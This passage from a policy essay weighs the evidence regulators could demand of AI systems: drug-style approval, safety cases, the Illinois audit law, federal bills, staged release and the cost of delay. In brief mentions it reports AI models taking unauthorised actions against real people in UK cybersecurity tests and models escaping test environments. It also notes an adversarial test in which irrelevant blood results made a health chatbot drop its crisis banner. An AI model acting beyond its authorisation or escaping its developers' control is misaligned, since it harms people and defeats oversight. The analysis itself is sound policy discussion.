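This approach is attractive mainly because it shifts the burden of proof. AI Now Institute's *What does the FDA do* points out that a manufacturer has to show its drug is safe, whereas enforcement after the fact often comes too late to repair the harm. The FDA also reviews a company's testing plans in advance. A similar review would make it harder for an AI company to try several tests and report only the one its model passed.

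The most common objection is that a foundation model has no single endpoint to test. The AI Now Institute (2024) thinks the FDA's approach works best for finished applications and could be unworkable for foundation models.

This is a good reason to certify benefits one use at a time, but it doesn't apply to every claim. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, so can many of the products built on it. It would be wasteful to test a thousand applications separately for this ability, and risky to leave the testing to whichever small company made each one. A regulator could test the model itself for dangerous abilities and require outcome evidence only from products that claim a benefit.

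Another objection is that harm may come before release. Unlike an untested drug in a laboratory freezer, an AI model can hurt people while its developer is still testing it. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, for example, models took unauthorised actions against real people. A regulator that examined a model only when the company wanted to sell it would be too late to prevent such actions.

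Drug regulation partly answers this objection, because a company usually needs the FDA's permission before it first gives a new drug to people, as well as before it sells the drug. The AI equivalent would be a review of how an AI company plans to isolate a model during tests and what it will let the model do internally. This would reach further into the company's research than a review at release, and companies would probably resist it.

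### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil installations in the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The company writes the argument and the regulator looks for flaws in it. A safety case suits AI because it can combine several kinds of evidence, as long as the company explains why each piece supports the claim.

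Suppose a company wants to offer a chatbot that tells adults how urgently they need medical care. It claims that people who use the chatbot reach emergency care no later than people who use the health service's website. Its argument might go like this:

1. Users in general reach care no later. *Outcome evidence:* the company randomly gives 20,000 people either the chatbot or the website, and telephones them two weeks later.
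2. The same is true of older people and those writing in a second language. *Subgroup evidence:* the company compares trial results within each group, and tests the chatbot on emergencies described by members of that group.
3. Misleading details don't stop the chatbot from recognising an emergency. *Adversarial evidence:* testers add normal test results or a relative's reassurance, and search for wordings that make it fail.
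4. The company will notice failures that the trial missed. *Monitoring evidence:* it follows up a random sample of users after release and shows that it can withdraw the chatbot within hours.

The outcome trial could easily miss harm to people with emergencies. If 2% of participants have a real emergency, each group has 200 emergencies. Suppose 10% of those in the website group get care too late. If the chatbot raised this to 15%, the trial would miss the increase about two times in three. An increase of that size would mean 100 more people getting emergency care too late for every 100,000 users.

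The company therefore has to rely heavily on written test cases, because testers can write thousands of emergency cases. But the tests of ChatGPT Health and newer models showed that results can depend on how the tester words the case and the form of answer the model has to give. The trial can also make the test results more believable, if the chatbot gives similar advice in the trial's real conversations and in test cases with the same symptoms.

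ChatGPT Health stopped showing a crisis banner to a suicidal patient when testers added irrelevant blood results. A single failure like that would defeat the third step of the argument, even if users did well on average. The company could fix the fault and test again, or narrow its claim by sending every conversation about suicide to a human helpline.

A safety case can also be well presented but wrong, especially since its author wants a particular conclusion. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying must be safe. This is an argument for paying independent reviewers to look for flaws in AI safety cases, and for giving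 them access to the systems.

### What laws on general-purpose AI ask for

OpenAI openly supported licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, before the US government became more worried that regulation would slow AI down. Licensing is now back in Congress. The main rules and proposals call for quite different evidence:

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Evidence it calls for |
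|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published in 2025 | The company's own tests for severe risks, often with outside evaluators, and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | A yearly independent audit of whether the company follows the law and its own safety framework |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | An assessment of the company's safety framework by a licensed outside body |
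| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Outside verification, followed by government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Tests by government evaluators before the company uses or releases a model |

None of these would require an outcome trial. They mostly concern catastrophes, so they call for evidence about misuse and severe failures, but little about whether a model helps people or treats groups equally.

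The EU's code comes closest to asking for a safety case. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. For the most powerful models, signatories must explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider the remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Those conditions could work much like grounds for withdrawing a certificate, although the companies write them themselves.

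#### The Illinois audit

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from trusting companies' own reports to verifying them.

The audit under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mainly verifies what the company did, not how the model behaves. Each large developer has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including its duty to follow that framework. The safeguards for independence are sensible. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, neither side may have a financial interest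 in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

But a company could set a lax threshold for dangerous abilities, follow it and pass. It can also face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time it fails to follow its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less.

The law would also do little about bad medical advice. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with certain weapons, unsupervised crime by the model, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. A chatbot whose mistakes killed 100 people in separate incidents would not meet this definition.

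AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends laws of this kind on the grounds that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. This is a reasonable argument for mandatory disclosure as a first step, since a published framework at least lets outsiders see when a company has set itself an easy standard. But the argument doesn't justify calling the resulting audit a certificate that the model is safe.

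#### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would close part of this gap. Licensed outside bodies would judge whether a company's framework is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk, and a separate auditor would check that the company followed it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The revised bill still has no binding federal safety standards (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*), so a lot would depend on what those bodies consider adequate.

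MONITOR would go further by requiring approval before release. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that President Trump had signed an executive order in June setting up voluntary federal reviews of new models. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

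SAFE AI deals most directly with harm before release, because government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models even before internal use. The government would set the safety standards and could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) gives escapes from test environments as one reason for the bill. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, when companies may have already replaced their current models several times.

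Advocates of binding rules also want the government to set the standard. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to require independent evaluations and enforceable standards that companies don't write themselves. This would stop companies from choosing easy tests, but the government would have to know which tests to require. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a framework proposed by OpenAI on these grounds, arguing that its severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on methods that do not yet exist.

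That objection is stronger for some claims than for others. Researchers know how to run a randomised trial and how to pay people to attack a model, but they have no good way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the result of an attack. Audits may begin before anyone decides what they should measure, since the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

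### Releasing a system in stages

A company can also gather outcome evidence after release while limiting the damage, by starting with a few users and adding more only if they do well. Suppose n people use the system in the first stage and none of them suffers some serious harm. By the rule of three, the rate of that harm is probably below 3/n. If the next stage has ten times as many users, the expected number harmed is at most about

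(3/n) × 10n = 30

This limit is the same whether the first stage had 100 users or 100,000. If the company only doubled the number of users, the limit would be six. Growing from 1,000 users to 10 million takes 14 doublings but only four tenfold steps, so growing faster means risking harm to more people at each step.

Staged release works best combined with the other kinds of evidence. Adversarial tests should come first, to look for failures too serious to allow even once. The early stages should include extra people from small groups, because a group that makes up 2% of users would contribute only 20 people to a first stage of 1,000. The company can also run a small outcome trial at each stage by randomly making some applicants wait and comparing their outcomes with those of the users.

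This is defensible when harms are reversible and the company sees them quickly. A chatbot that helps patients book appointments is a good candidate. If it sends patients to the wrong clinic, they complain within days, the company switches it off, and the clinics rebook them.

The method fails when harms are slow. Suppose each stage lasts a month and has ten times as many users as the one before, starting with 1,000. If a harm takes three months to appear, the company will be letting in a million users just as the first cases emerge. Loss of skill among doctors and cancers that software missed could both be harms of this sort.

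Tracking outcomes during a small release is also a poor way to test for misuse. Someone who discovers an attack during that release has good reason to save it until the system is widely used. The victims may not be users, in which case they won't appear in the company's follow-up. And if a company publishes a model's weights, people can keep copies, so the company can't withdraw the model when the results are bad. For a model that might help someone start an epidemic, even one case is too many, so the limit of 30 is too high.

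### Whether the evidence is worth the delay

A serious objection to strict approval is that demanding every kind of evidence would keep useful systems from people who need them. Even in the fairly quick Kenyan trial, the model was old by the time the results appeared. If a system works, people go without its help while they wait for the evidence.

Some rough numbers show when testing is worth the wait. Suppose a health assistant would prevent 100 serious harms a month, but there is a 5% chance that it has a hidden fault that would cause 10,000 before anyone stopped it. Six months of testing would have an even chance of finding the fault. The delay costs 600 harms, and on average the testing prevents

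0.05 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 250

The critics would be right in this case. But if one month of adversarial testing had the same chance of finding the fault, it would result in 100 harms and prevent 250. If the fault could cause 100,000 harms, even six months of testing would be worthwhile, because it would prevent 2,500 harms on average.

A regulator also doesn't need every kind of evidence for every system. A company that makes no medical claims for its chatbot needn't run a medical trial before selling it to programmers, though it should still check how the chatbot responds when they ask about chest pain. Much of the work can be done in parallel, so testers can attack the model while a small trial is under way. Waiting is most justified when a failure would be severe and irreversible, but more months of ordinary use are unlikely to provide the missing evidence in those cases. It would be more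 useful to spend that time attacking the model and testing the company's ability to contain it.
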